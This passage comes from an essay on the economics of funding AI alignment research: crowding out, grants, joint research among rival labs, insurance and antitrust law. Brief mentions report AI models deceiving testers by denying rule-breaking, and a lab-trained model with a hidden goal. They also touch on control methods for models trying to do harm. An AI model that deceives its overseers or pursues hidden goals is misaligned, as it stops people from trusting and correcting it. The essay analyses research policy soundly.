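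The fall in the labs' budgets can also overstate the loss of usable knowledge. If only half of each lab's research spills over to the others, four labs spend a total of $160 million, partly on repeating each other's work. A $40 million grant for published research then leads them to cut their own spending by $64 million, but each lab has the same amount of usable knowledge as before, because all of them can use everything the foundation pays for.

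### What weakens the result

The neutrality result is fragile. The next table shows what the same $40 million grant does to four labs that were spending $100 million, when one assumption changes at a time:

| Assumption | Labs' own spending | Total research |
|---|---|---|
| Labs want more research as they get richer | $63m | $103m |
| Labs also gain from doing research themselves | $84m | $124m |
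| Half the grant pays for work labs would never fund | $80m | $120m |
| The funder matches labs' spending | $100m | $140m |

Greater wealth adds little alignment research, and on this account the grant crowds out more of the labs' own spending when there are more labs. The table assumes that a lab working alone would put a quarter of any extra money into alignment. The grant would add $10 million of research with one such lab, $3 million with four, and less than $2 million with eight, because each lab also cuts back in response to the spending the others maintain.

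A stronger reason for doubt is that people get satisfaction from their own giving. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, calls this satisfaction a "warm glow" and shows that it makes crowding out incomplete, since someone else's donation is not a perfect substitute for one's own. *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* points out that charities would have little use for fundraisers if donors cared only about the total given.

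A lab can behave this way even without a warm-glow motive, because it gets credit with recruits and customers only for work it does itself, and it needs its own researchers to use what others publish. In the table, half the value of a lab's last dollar of alignment research is assumed to come from private benefits like these.

How far such motives limit crowding out depends on the number of donors. *Altruistic and Joy-of-Giving Motivations in Charitable Behavior* (Ribar and Wilhelm, 2002) shows that as the number of donors grows, crowding out usually approaches either zero or dollar for dollar. Each new donor adds to crowding out by giving less, which offsets part of whatever increase the others have left. But when many people give, another dollar of the public good may be worth so little to each of them that they keep giving only for the pleasure of it, and a grant then hardly changes how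 much they give.

Ribar and Wilhelm tested whether US government funding crowds out private donations to 125 international relief and development charities, using data from 1986 to 1992, and found little sign that it does. They note that experiments, which use small groups, have found much more crowding out. The labs are also a small group, while the charities have many donors, so the experiments are probably the better guide to how the labs would respond to outside funding.

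*Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* tested Warr's theorem directly in an experiment and found that moving income between players did not change their total contributions. Players who lost income cut their contributions by less than the theory predicts, and players who gained income raised theirs by less than it predicts, so the two errors roughly cancelled. An outside grant makes every lab better off, so errors of this kind would all be in the same direction and would not cancel. The labs would therefore cut their own spending by less than the full $40 million.

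Barbieri and Malueg show that when contributors don't know how much the others value the good, they may cut their own contributions by less than, exactly or even more than a dollar for each dollar of outside money. Labs know little about each other's safety budgets, so theory alone isn't enough to predict how they would respond.

### Choosing work that labs won't drop

A funder can avoid much of the problem by paying for research that labs would never have done, because the labs then have no similar work to cut. But labs may be ignoring a topic because it is unpromising, in which case the grant adds spending without adding much safety. A lab may also keep its total budget the same after a grant but move its researchers to another topic. The funder has then changed the mix of research in a way it did not choose, although the result may still be useful.

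Some outside work gives labs a reason to spend more. In the earlier example, a technique that cost $10 million was worth $22 million to the lab that paid for it. If the project had only a 30% chance of success, its expected value to the lab would be $6.6 million, less than it cost, and the lab wouldn't fund it. Suppose a university group then publishes a test that lets researchers check early on whether their approach is working, and the chance of success rises to 60%. The expected value is now $13.2 million, so the lab goes ahead. Economists call this crowding in. Outside work that makes research more productive doesn't always have this effect, because a lab might instead decide that it can learn what it needs for less money.

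Matching grants reduce the labs' cost of each extra dollar of research. If a foundation pays about 29 cents of every dollar spent on the four labs' shared research, total spending reaches $140 million, of which the foundation pays $40 million. The labs' own spending stays at $100 million, so the whole grant adds to research. Faias and colleagues cite a proof that small matching grants can make everyone better off when everyone contributes. However, labs could relabel product work as alignment research, and a funder would find it hard to object because some work, such as training on human feedback, is both.

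A shortage of researchers can waste a grant even if no lab cuts its budget. Suppose the labs spend $100 million on 100 researchers at $1 million each, a foundation adds $40 million, and nobody else can do the work. Pay rises to $1.4 million and the same 100 people do the same amount of research. If a 10% rise in pay instead attracts about 10% more researchers, the money employs 118 people at $1.18 million each, so research grows by about 18% while spending grows by 40%. Austan Goolsbee found in 1998 that US government research funding had raised scientists' pay, and that studies that ignored this might have overstated the funding's benefits by 30% to 50%.

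This problem is smaller for grants that bring in people from other fields than for grants that help a nonprofit outbid a lab for an experienced engineer.

### Evidence from other kinds of research

Economists have long argued about whether government money replaces companies' own research spending. Paul David, Bronwyn Hall and Andrew Toole (2000) reviewed 35 years of statistical studies in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* Of 33 results they compared, 11 suggested that public money replaced private money overall. This finding was more common in studies of firms or parts of firms (nine of 19 results) than in studies of whole industries or countries (two of 14).

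Studies of whole industries can detect benefits to companies that got no grant. But when a field becomes promising, governments and companies both spend more on it, which looks like crowding in even if the grants had no effect. Studies of firms have a similar problem if officials choose companies that were about to expand their research anyway. David, Hall and Toole criticised much of the literature for failing to deal with this, and considered the evidence inconclusive.

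In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen used defence research budgets to predict how much government money each industry would receive, regardless of its commercial prospects. Countries change these budgets largely for political and military reasons, and some industries, such as aerospace, always get a large share. The economists applied the method to industries in rich countries and to individual French firms.

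The 2019 working paper "The Intellectual Spoils of War?" found that a 10% increase in government-funded research led companies to fund about 4% more research themselves. The published version puts the increase at 5% to 6%. Research employment also rose, so the money did not all go into higher pay. Company research in the same industry in other countries increased too.

If those percentages held for alignment, and labs spent $100 million while outsiders spent $40 million, an extra $4 million from outsiders would lead the labs to spend $4 million to $6 million more. The neutrality result predicts that the labs would instead spend $4 million less.

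There are good reasons to doubt that the defence result applies to alignment research. Most of the government money in that study went to companies, which could spend it on laboratories and staff that also served their commercial work. Outside alignment money mostly goes to nonprofits and universities. Defence companies can also expect the government to buy what they develop, while AI labs have no comparable customer for a technique that prevents a rare catastrophe. Finally, aerospace firms usually increase their research spending to beat competitors. AI labs with the same motive might respond to outside alignment work by spending more on capability research.

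The defence result is more relevant to alignment work that improves products. If a grant helps someone find a way to make AI agents more reliable, labs may well spend heavily to develop it, as they did with human feedback. The grant would then have crowded in lab spending, though in an area where labs already had the most reason to pay.

### Where the outside money comes from

Alignment research is still a small field by the standards of the AI industry. In *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, Fox (March 2025) estimated that the world, including the labs, spent less than $400 million a year on it. Fox reached this rough estimate by adding $100 million for government institutes to another author's figure of at most $176 million for companies, philanthropists and academics, then allowing a generous margin because public data are scarce. Spending has probably risen a good deal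 since.

The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund for independent researchers. It started in July 2025 with just over £15 million and had £27 million by February 2026, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with grants of £50,000 to £1 million.

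Several of those projects are very different from what a lab would normally fund. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and a Stanford team led by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli is testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. The number of applicants also suggests that the supply of researchers can grow more than the labs' bidding for famous ones implies, although many may lack the experience to lead a project.

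Some of the fund's money comes from the labs. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are also backers. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that OpenAI has no say in choosing projects and wanted to support ideas that might not fit any one organisation's plans. That makes the research independent, but the money still comes from a lab. If OpenAI took the £5.6 million from its own alignment budget, total spending on alignment research did not change. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* quotes OpenAI's vice-president of research, Mia Glaese, as saying that the grant "complements our internal alignment work", but a lab could say this even if it had cut that work.

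The UK AI Security Institute had planned to open a second funding round in the summer of 2026. By August, its *The Alignment Project* page said a similar programme was unlikely that year, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants.

Philanthropy now provides larger sums. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave $160 million to a new nonprofit called Resolution, according to *Open Thread 445*, an August 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Resolution, where Geoffrey Irving leads the research, wants to combine automated alignment research with theory and argues that this takes a large organisation with a lot of computing power. The grant equals 40% of Fox's upper estimate for annual global spending, though it will probably last several years. Resolution had nearly 30 staff within months, but some already worked in the field, because it had merged with another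 research group, Timaeus.

Coefficient Giving also gave $36 million to Redwood Research, the nonprofit that helped investigate OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Through *Project Tailwind*, Coefficient Giving is also looking for founders to start new organisations to work on safety problems "that no one owns", which is a sensible way to avoid paying for work the labs would have done themselves.

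Even this money has ties to a lab. Coefficient Giving's main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and the couple's stake was worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. They moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025 so that any large profit would go to philanthropy. The grants still count as outside funding for the theory because Anthropic doesn't decide how to spend the money, but the amount available depends partly on how well Anthropic does.

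That dependence may grow. Stan describes future giving, estimated at $40 billion a year, that depends on two AI companies listing their shares. The money may never arrive, and only part of it could go to alignment research. But if even 1% did, it would equal Fox's estimate for the whole world.

Other funding comes partly or wholly from the labs. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported nonprofit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Those four companies and several philanthropists launched its AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million, of which only the philanthropists' share was outside funding. In August 2026 the lab Thinking Machines offered safety researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for its own training service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). The credits probably cost the lab less than their face value, and researchers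 learn to use its product by spending them.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is the hardest funder to classify. In October 2025 it pledged $25 billion to health research and what it calls AI resilience, without saying how much would go to alignment. It is legally separate from the company, but most of its wealth is in OpenAI shares, and it could tell the company to do more alignment research instead of paying others. Its grants are better counted as lab money unless it can show that they don't affect OpenAI's own spending.

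Fox's proposed Global Alignment Fund would be large enough to avoid most of these complications. Fox estimates that if 11 countries with AI safety institutes, or plans for one, each contributed 1% of their annual research spending, the world's alignment spending would rise almost tenfold. Even if labs cut all their own alignment spending, they would withdraw less than $400 million on Fox's figures, while the fund would add nearly $4 billion. A shortage of researchers would be a much more serious obstacle than crowding out.

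### The topics that labs left to others

A funder who wants to avoid replacing labs' spending needs to know what the labs are working on. The best attempt to find out is now old. Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, sorted by topic 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Much of the work was on improving human feedback and on interpretability.

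*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) identified three topics on which the companies had published little or nothing and seemed unlikely to do much more without outside help:

- Model organisms of misalignment are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, so that they can study how the problem arises and test ways to fix it.
- Multi-agent safety deals with harm that arises when many AI systems interact.
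- Safety by design means building a system so that its structure makes it safe, instead of correcting its behaviour afterwards.

Companies may have avoided model organisms partly because a model that misbehaves alarmingly could encourage regulation. That explanation holds only if they expected to succeed in making such a model, because repeated failure would have been good news about alignment and an argument for lighter rules.

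Some of the list is now out of date. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model with a hidden goal to see whether teams of auditors could find it, so at least one lab now does substantial work on model organisms. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in 2026 gave every lab a commercial reason to study what groups of agents do. Safety by design still seems to depend mostly on outsiders. One of the Alignment Project's grants went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for a system called Scientist AI. One component of the system proposes hypotheses, and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them.

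The mapping also found no company papers on AI control, which aims to keep a model from doing harm even if it is trying to. It said this neglect was unlikely to last, since labs would need such methods for their own products, and Google DeepMind's safety paper of April 2025 covered them at length. A foundation that funded control heavily in 2024 might therefore have paid for some work that labs were about to do anyway, though it might also have persuaded them to start sooner.

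Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2025 or 2026. Counting papers also misses unpublished work and gives a short note the same weight as a project that took 20 people a year. If a foundation funds whatever labs neglect, a lab that expects this has a reason to go on neglecting those topics.

### What would make crowding out measurable

Nobody can measure how much outside grants replace labs' own alignment spending, because labs don't publish their alignment budgets. Papers and staff lists show some of the work labs do, but not what they spend on it or what they would have spent without the grants.

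The most useful data would be each lab's yearly spending on alignment, broken down by topic and by whether it went to salaries, computing or grants to others. The labs would have to use the same definitions, since a lab that counted all its training on human feedback would appear to spend far more than one that counted only tests for deception. Researchers would also need the number of people working on each topic and their average pay, to tell whether increased spending went to more research or higher salaries. An auditor or a government institute could collect the figures in confidence and publish totals.

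With those figures, economists could check whether labs cut spending on a topic after outsiders began to fund it, compared with topics that got no new money. They would have to account for the AI boom, which can raise both labs' budgets and philanthropists' fortunes, making it look as if grants cause labs to spend more. The estimates would be imprecise because there are so few labs, but economists could probably still detect a lab cutting its spending on a topic by nearly the full amount of each new grant.

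Some evidence could be gathered more easily. The Alignment Project shortlisted 101 proposals and turned down 41. It could compare the weakest proposals it funded with the strongest it rejected, to see whether the rejected projects went ahead anyway with money from a lab or a foundation. Its decision not to repeat the programme in 2026 allows another test. If labs had been relying on the programme, they should now spend more on the kinds of work it supported.

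## Joint funding and sharing arrangements among competing labs

Labs can also pool their own money for alignment research. As the earlier worked example showed, pooling corrects the knowledge spillover but not the catastrophe externality.

### When rivals choose their research together

Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin published the standard model of joint research between competitors in 1988, in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*. In the model, two firms sell the same product. Each firm first chooses how much research to do to lower its unit cost, and then how much to sell. Research that takes *x* dollars off a firm's unit cost also takes β*x* dollars off its rival's.

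If the price falls by $1 for every extra million units on the market, firm *i* sells, in millions of units,

$$q_i = \frac{m + (2-\beta)x_i + (2\beta-1)x_j}{3}$$

where *m* is the gap between the highest price any customer would pay and the unit cost before any research.

The term 2β − 1 gives the effect of the rival's research on firm *i*. Leaked results lower firm *i*'s costs, which raises its sales by an amount proportional to 2β. But the research also lowers the rival's own costs, which lets it take customers from firm *i*, a loss represented by the −1. The two effects cancel when β is one half, so firm *i* gains from its rival's research when β is higher and loses when β is lower.

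A firm that decides alone ignores what its research does to its rival. Two firms that choose their research together, to maximise their joint profit, take it into account. They therefore spend more than separate firms when β is above one half, and less when it is below. Suppose *m* is $100 and it costs 2*x*² million dollars to cut the unit cost by *x* dollars:

| Spillover rate, β | Research spending by each firm, deciding separately | Research spending by each firm, deciding together |
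|---|---|---|
| 0 | $313m | $69m |
| 0.25 | $245m | $116m |
| 0.5 | $181m | $181m |
| 0.75 | $125m | $275m |
| 1 | $78m | $408m |

The threshold stays at one half regardless of the number of firms. But in a larger industry, each firm's research affects more rivals, so deciding jointly makes a bigger difference.

Here the firms coordinate their budgets while results leak as before. Morton Kamien, Eitan Muller and Israel Zang (1992), in *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels*, also considered firms that share all their results, which raises β to 1. They found that firms that share everything but set their own budgets make less technical progress than firms that work separately, and charge higher prices. Firms that share everything and also set their budgets together bring the largest combined benefit to customers and producers, at least when they compete by choosing how much to sell. The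 example gives the same pattern if β starts at 0.25:

| What the firms do | Research spending by each | Fall in each firm's unit cost | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work separately | $245m | $13.80 | $1,195m |
| Only set budgets together | $116m | $9.50 | $1,217m |
| Only share results | $78m | $12.50 | $1,328m |
| Share results and set budgets together | $408m | $28.60 | $1,429m |

Firms profit from sharing results even without a joint budget, largely because they can cut their own research by two-thirds. An agreement among AI labs to share safety findings could likewise lead them to cut their own safety research, unless it also settled who would pay for future work.

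The spillover threshold of one half exists because the firms take customers from each other. Research that only prevents catastrophes doesn't win customers from rivals, so a joint decision raises spending on it at any spillover rate above zero. The threshold matters for research that also improves products, such as work on human feedback. If little of that research spills over to rivals, labs with a joint budget could save money by agreeing to do less of it.

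### What labs have pooled so far

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing the competing labs have to a joint research body. Its AI Safety Fund pays independent researchers, and labs that gave nothing can use whatever those researchers publish. The fund started with about $10 million, roughly 2.5% of Fox's upper estimate of annual global spending on alignment, so it does little to correct the labs' underspending.

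In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, listed six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and found very few public details of how the sharing works. By August 2026 the Forum's home page listed only Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, although Amazon and Meta may still be members.

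Information shared only among members is a club good. Keeping it from outsiders makes sense when an attacker could use it, but then a lab such as xAI or DeepSeek, neither of which is on Felstead's list, has to discover the same weakness itself. The agreement resembles the third row of the table because members share findings but don't jointly fund the research. They may not cut their own research much in response, because each lab still has to fix its own model after being warned about a flaw.

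In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each used their own staff to test the other's models, so neither could get an outside test without providing one. Both published their results, which other labs could read for free, but nobody tested those labs' models as part of the exchange. According to Mint, Anthropic's models were more likely to deceive testers by denying that they had broken a rule, and OpenAI's were more likely to help with requests that could cause real harm. The exercise covered only publicly available models. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that the companies may have left out unreleased models for fear of attracting regulators.

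In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies had come close to a further agreement. This one would have been legally binding, according to *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a summary on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The companies and their lawyers had discussed it earlier in the year. Each company would have tested the other's commercial models through the paid developer API and promised not to keep the other's data. Unreleased models were again excluded.

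Later reports conflict on whether the talks continued. Mint described them as under way, but three days later Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the companies had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. Ehsan relied on a podcast's summary of the coverage, which is weak evidence, but this account fits the original headline better than Mint's. No signed agreement seems to have followed.

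Ehsan offers two possible reasons. One is that a tester could train its own model on the answers it collected, but this would not explain much, because both companies could already buy access to each other's commercial models. The other, liability, is more convincing, because a rival's warning could become evidence against the lab in court, as could the lab's own paper about a flaw. Elon Musk, who has proposed similar tests, said that a lab that released a model despite such a warning would face enormous liability. That risk would give the lab a strong reason to fix the problem, but its lawyers might prefer never to receive the warning.

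Mutual testing also becomes harder to organise as the number of labs grows. If every pair of labs needs its own contract, four labs need six contracts and eight need 28. A shared evaluator needs only one contract with each lab. METR, which is already assessing OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, will also work at Anthropic, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Six METR staff will have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk team, though not to user data, legal material or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can ask METR to black out information in categories defined in advance, but cannot stop it from publishing. METR can use the skills it gains at one lab when it tests the other's models, and neither lab has to open its systems to a competitor.

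| Arrangement | Who pays | Who may use the results | What labs outside it get | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | Four companies and several philanthropists | Anyone, once researchers publish | Free use of the published research | Launched in October 2023 |
| Forum's information-sharing agreement | Members bear their own costs | Members | Nothing, unless a member also publishes | Announced in March 2025 |
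| OpenAI–Anthropic tests | Each company, for its own testers | Anyone | The published results, but no test of their own models | Completed in 2025 |
| Binding testing agreement | Each company, for its own testers | OpenAI and Anthropic, with no reported duty to publish | Unclear | Apparently never signed |

### How to make every lab pay

A lab that can use a pool's published research for free may prefer to stay out of the pool. Return to the earlier model of *N* labs, in which four labs that publish everything spend $25 million each when they act separately, and suppose that those in a pool choose the budget that is best for its members:

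| Labs in the pool | Total research | Payment by each member | Gain to each member, compared with no pool | Gain to each lab outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | $200m | $100m | −$6m | $94m |
| Three | $300m | $100m | $35m | $135m |
| Four | $400m | $100m | $64m | – |

All four labs are better off in a full pool than with no pool. But each would gain $135 million if the other three went ahead without it, more than twice what it gains by joining. An agreement that relies on goodwill could therefore lose its members one by one.

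An assurance contract addresses this by making each pledge binding only if enough others pledge. If the pool needs all four labs, a lab that refuses to sign cancels the pool and gains nothing, so signing is the better choice. If it needs only three, each lab can hope to benefit while the other three pay. But if all four must sign, a single lab that cares little about alignment can block the pool. The threat to cancel is also hard to believe, since the other three would still gain $35 million each by going ahead. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed that the organiser pay a bonus to everyone who pledged if the contract falls short, which gives even a lab that expects failure a reason to sign.

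A government could instead impose a levy on every lab and spend the money on published research. A small levy might only replace money the labs would have spent on research anyway, but in the example a levy of $100 million per lab would bring total research spending to the $400 million that is best for the four labs together. But the levy would not cover foreign labs, and officials would have to choose the projects.

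A prize leaves that choice to researchers, because the sponsor pays only for success. It works best when nobody knows which approach will succeed but everyone can recognise a solution. A judge could check whether a monitor catches a known kind of cheating, but verifying that a model has stopped deceiving people is much harder. Competitors also have a reason to hide their failures from each other, which leads to the duplicated work described earlier. Labs can also free-ride by letting others fund the prize, unless a levy or a binding agreement makes them contribute.

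Trout favours insurance. Insurers in other industries have sometimes paid for safety research and shared the results with their customers, because fewer accidents mean fewer claims. Suppose there are four labs, and a technique that costs $10 million to develop would cut each lab's chance of a $5 billion accident by 1 in 1,000. An insurer that covers only one lab would save $5 million in expected claims and wouldn't fund the research, but one that covers all four would save $20 million and would fund it. If four insurers each covered one lab, they would be tempted to free-ride on each other as the labs do.

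Trout therefore wants a single specialised insurer for the major AI developers, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. Part of each lab's premium would in effect pay for shared research. Trout does not expect such an insurer to form without government intervention. He proposes requiring labs to buy catastrophe cover and banning them from insuring themselves through a subsidiary set up for the purpose, which would prevent any lab from staying out of the pool.

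If an accident at a nuclear plant costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, US law requires the owners of the other large reactors to help pay. Each owner therefore has a financial reason to care how carefully the others run their plants.

Insurance has limits, several of which Trout concedes. An insured company has less reason to be careful, so insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's checks more than make up for this. Insurers have sometimes charged too little to win business, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information. Another objection is that nobody knows how to price the risks of the most advanced AI systems. If the insurer is a mutual, the labs that own it could also tell it to be lenient with them.

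An insurer also has reason to fund research only in proportion to what it might have to pay out. In the original worked example, the technique cuts the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 100,000 at each lab. If the insurer covers each lab for $20 billion, the technique reduces its expected payouts by only $800,000 across all four labs, so the insurer will not spend $10 million to develop it. The research would break even only if the cover reached $250 billion per lab. An insurance pool is much better suited to research on accidents costing a few billion dollars than on the worst catastrophes.

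### What US law permits

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. As Felstead explains, courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harm.

A joint alignment research programme would normally fall under the rule of reason. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees this treatment for qualifying joint ventures, whose work can include theory, experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research results. If such a venture loses an antitrust lawsuit, it can limit the damages to the actual harm rather than the usual triple. But the act excludes agreements to restrict output, so four labs that jointly paid for interpretability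 research would face much less legal risk than four that agreed to delay their next models. The law thus favours something close to the arrangement that benefits customers most in Kamien, Muller and Zang's model, in which firms share research but still compete on sales.

A coordinated pause is the hardest case. If labs agreed to stop developing a type of model when one of them finds a dangerous ability, a court could see the agreement as an illegal limit on output. Felstead notes that even OpenAI's charter raises this problem. In the charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first. OpenAI could legally stop competing on its own, but it would probably need an agreement with the other company to help.

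Labs are unsure what cooperation antitrust law allows, partly because they have no current guidelines. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew guidance from 2000 that had described kinds of cooperation they were unlikely to challenge. Earlier that year, Anthropic had asked regulators to explain what safety coordination is legal. The agencies are now rewriting the guidance, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked antitrust experts what it should cover. AI Central reports that one research group recommended protecting joint research by companies with up to 25% of a market. That might help smaller developers, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together would probably exceed that limit.

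Officials seem willing to offer guidance but not an antitrust exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson opposed withdrawing the old guidelines but said in September 2026 that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, who oversees antitrust at the Justice Department, offered to meet with any lab that has a concern. Labs can also ask the department to review a specific plan in advance. Jonathan Kanter, who ran its antitrust division under President Biden, said genuine work on safety and security needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it.

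The labs disagree about whether they need an antitrust waiver to cooperate on safety. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said on 15 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google didn't need one, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Amodei has asked for a narrow waiver, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. These positions are easier to reconcile if they concern different activities. Companies can probably run joint tests and share research under existing law, but a joint slowdown is much riskier legally.

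Friendly regulators cannot remove all the antitrust risk, because customers and competitors can sue too. One new lawsuit accuses leading developers of coordinating to slow AI down, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). Agency guidance might influence a court but would not bind it. The risk of private lawsuits is therefore the best argument for an exemption from Congress.

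Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrow antitrust exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract their data. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still negotiating additions to the bill at the end of November, so the exemption was not yet law. If the final version leaves it out, its supporters will probably have to start again in the new Congress in January.

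The exemption would do more to protect exchanges like the Forum's than it would for joint research, which already has some protection, or for an agreement on pace, which is not on the reported list. A 2015 law provides a precedent by letting companies share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. Such information rarely reveals a company's prices or plans. Information about AI safety is harder to separate from commercial secrets, because a warning about what an unreleased model can do also reveals to competitors how good the model is.

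### The danger of collusion

Competing labs could share an expensive safety technique and quietly agree that none of them would adopt it. In the 1950s, American carmakers agreed to share patents on pollution controls without charging each other. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four main companies and their trade association of using this arrangement to delay the devices, and they settled without admitting it. The devices made cars more expensive, and few buyers would pay extra for cleaner air, so the companies had reason to make sure that none of them installed them first.

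Tomaso Duso, Lars-Hendrik Röller and Jo Seldeslachts found broader evidence of collusion in *Collusion through Joint R&D* (2014). They studied joint ventures registered under the US law on cooperative research and checked whether members lost market share, which can be a sign of collusion because companies that sell less in order to raise prices lose sales to other companies. They found this pattern in large networks of ventures between direct competitors. Ventures between companies that did not compete seemed to make their members more efficient. The leading AI labs compete directly, so the finding about competitors is more relevant to them, though it comes from other industries.

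Some of the labs also share investors. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, and both Microsoft and Google have invested in Anthropic, which competes with Google. An investor with stakes in two rivals gains less when one takes customers from the other. AI Central also points to Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected companies exclusive access to its Mythos model to look for security flaws. Critics argue the arrangement could break antitrust law. Restricting access to a dangerous model may be justified, but it also gives the members a tool their competitors cannot buy.

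A voluntary research pool and a secret agreement to collude are both easier to sustain among three labs than among eight. Three labs can agree on a research budget, notice if one stops paying and exclude a lab that refuses to join, and they could fix release dates in the same way. A pool is less dangerous to competition if any lab can join on the same terms, if it publishes its results, and if an independent manager runs it without discussing prices or release dates. These conditions would make it harder to disguise collusion as safety research, though the labs could still collude elsewhere. But publishing the results would again tempt labs to stay out and use them for free, so an open pool depends more on a levy, compulsory insurance or an assurance contract.
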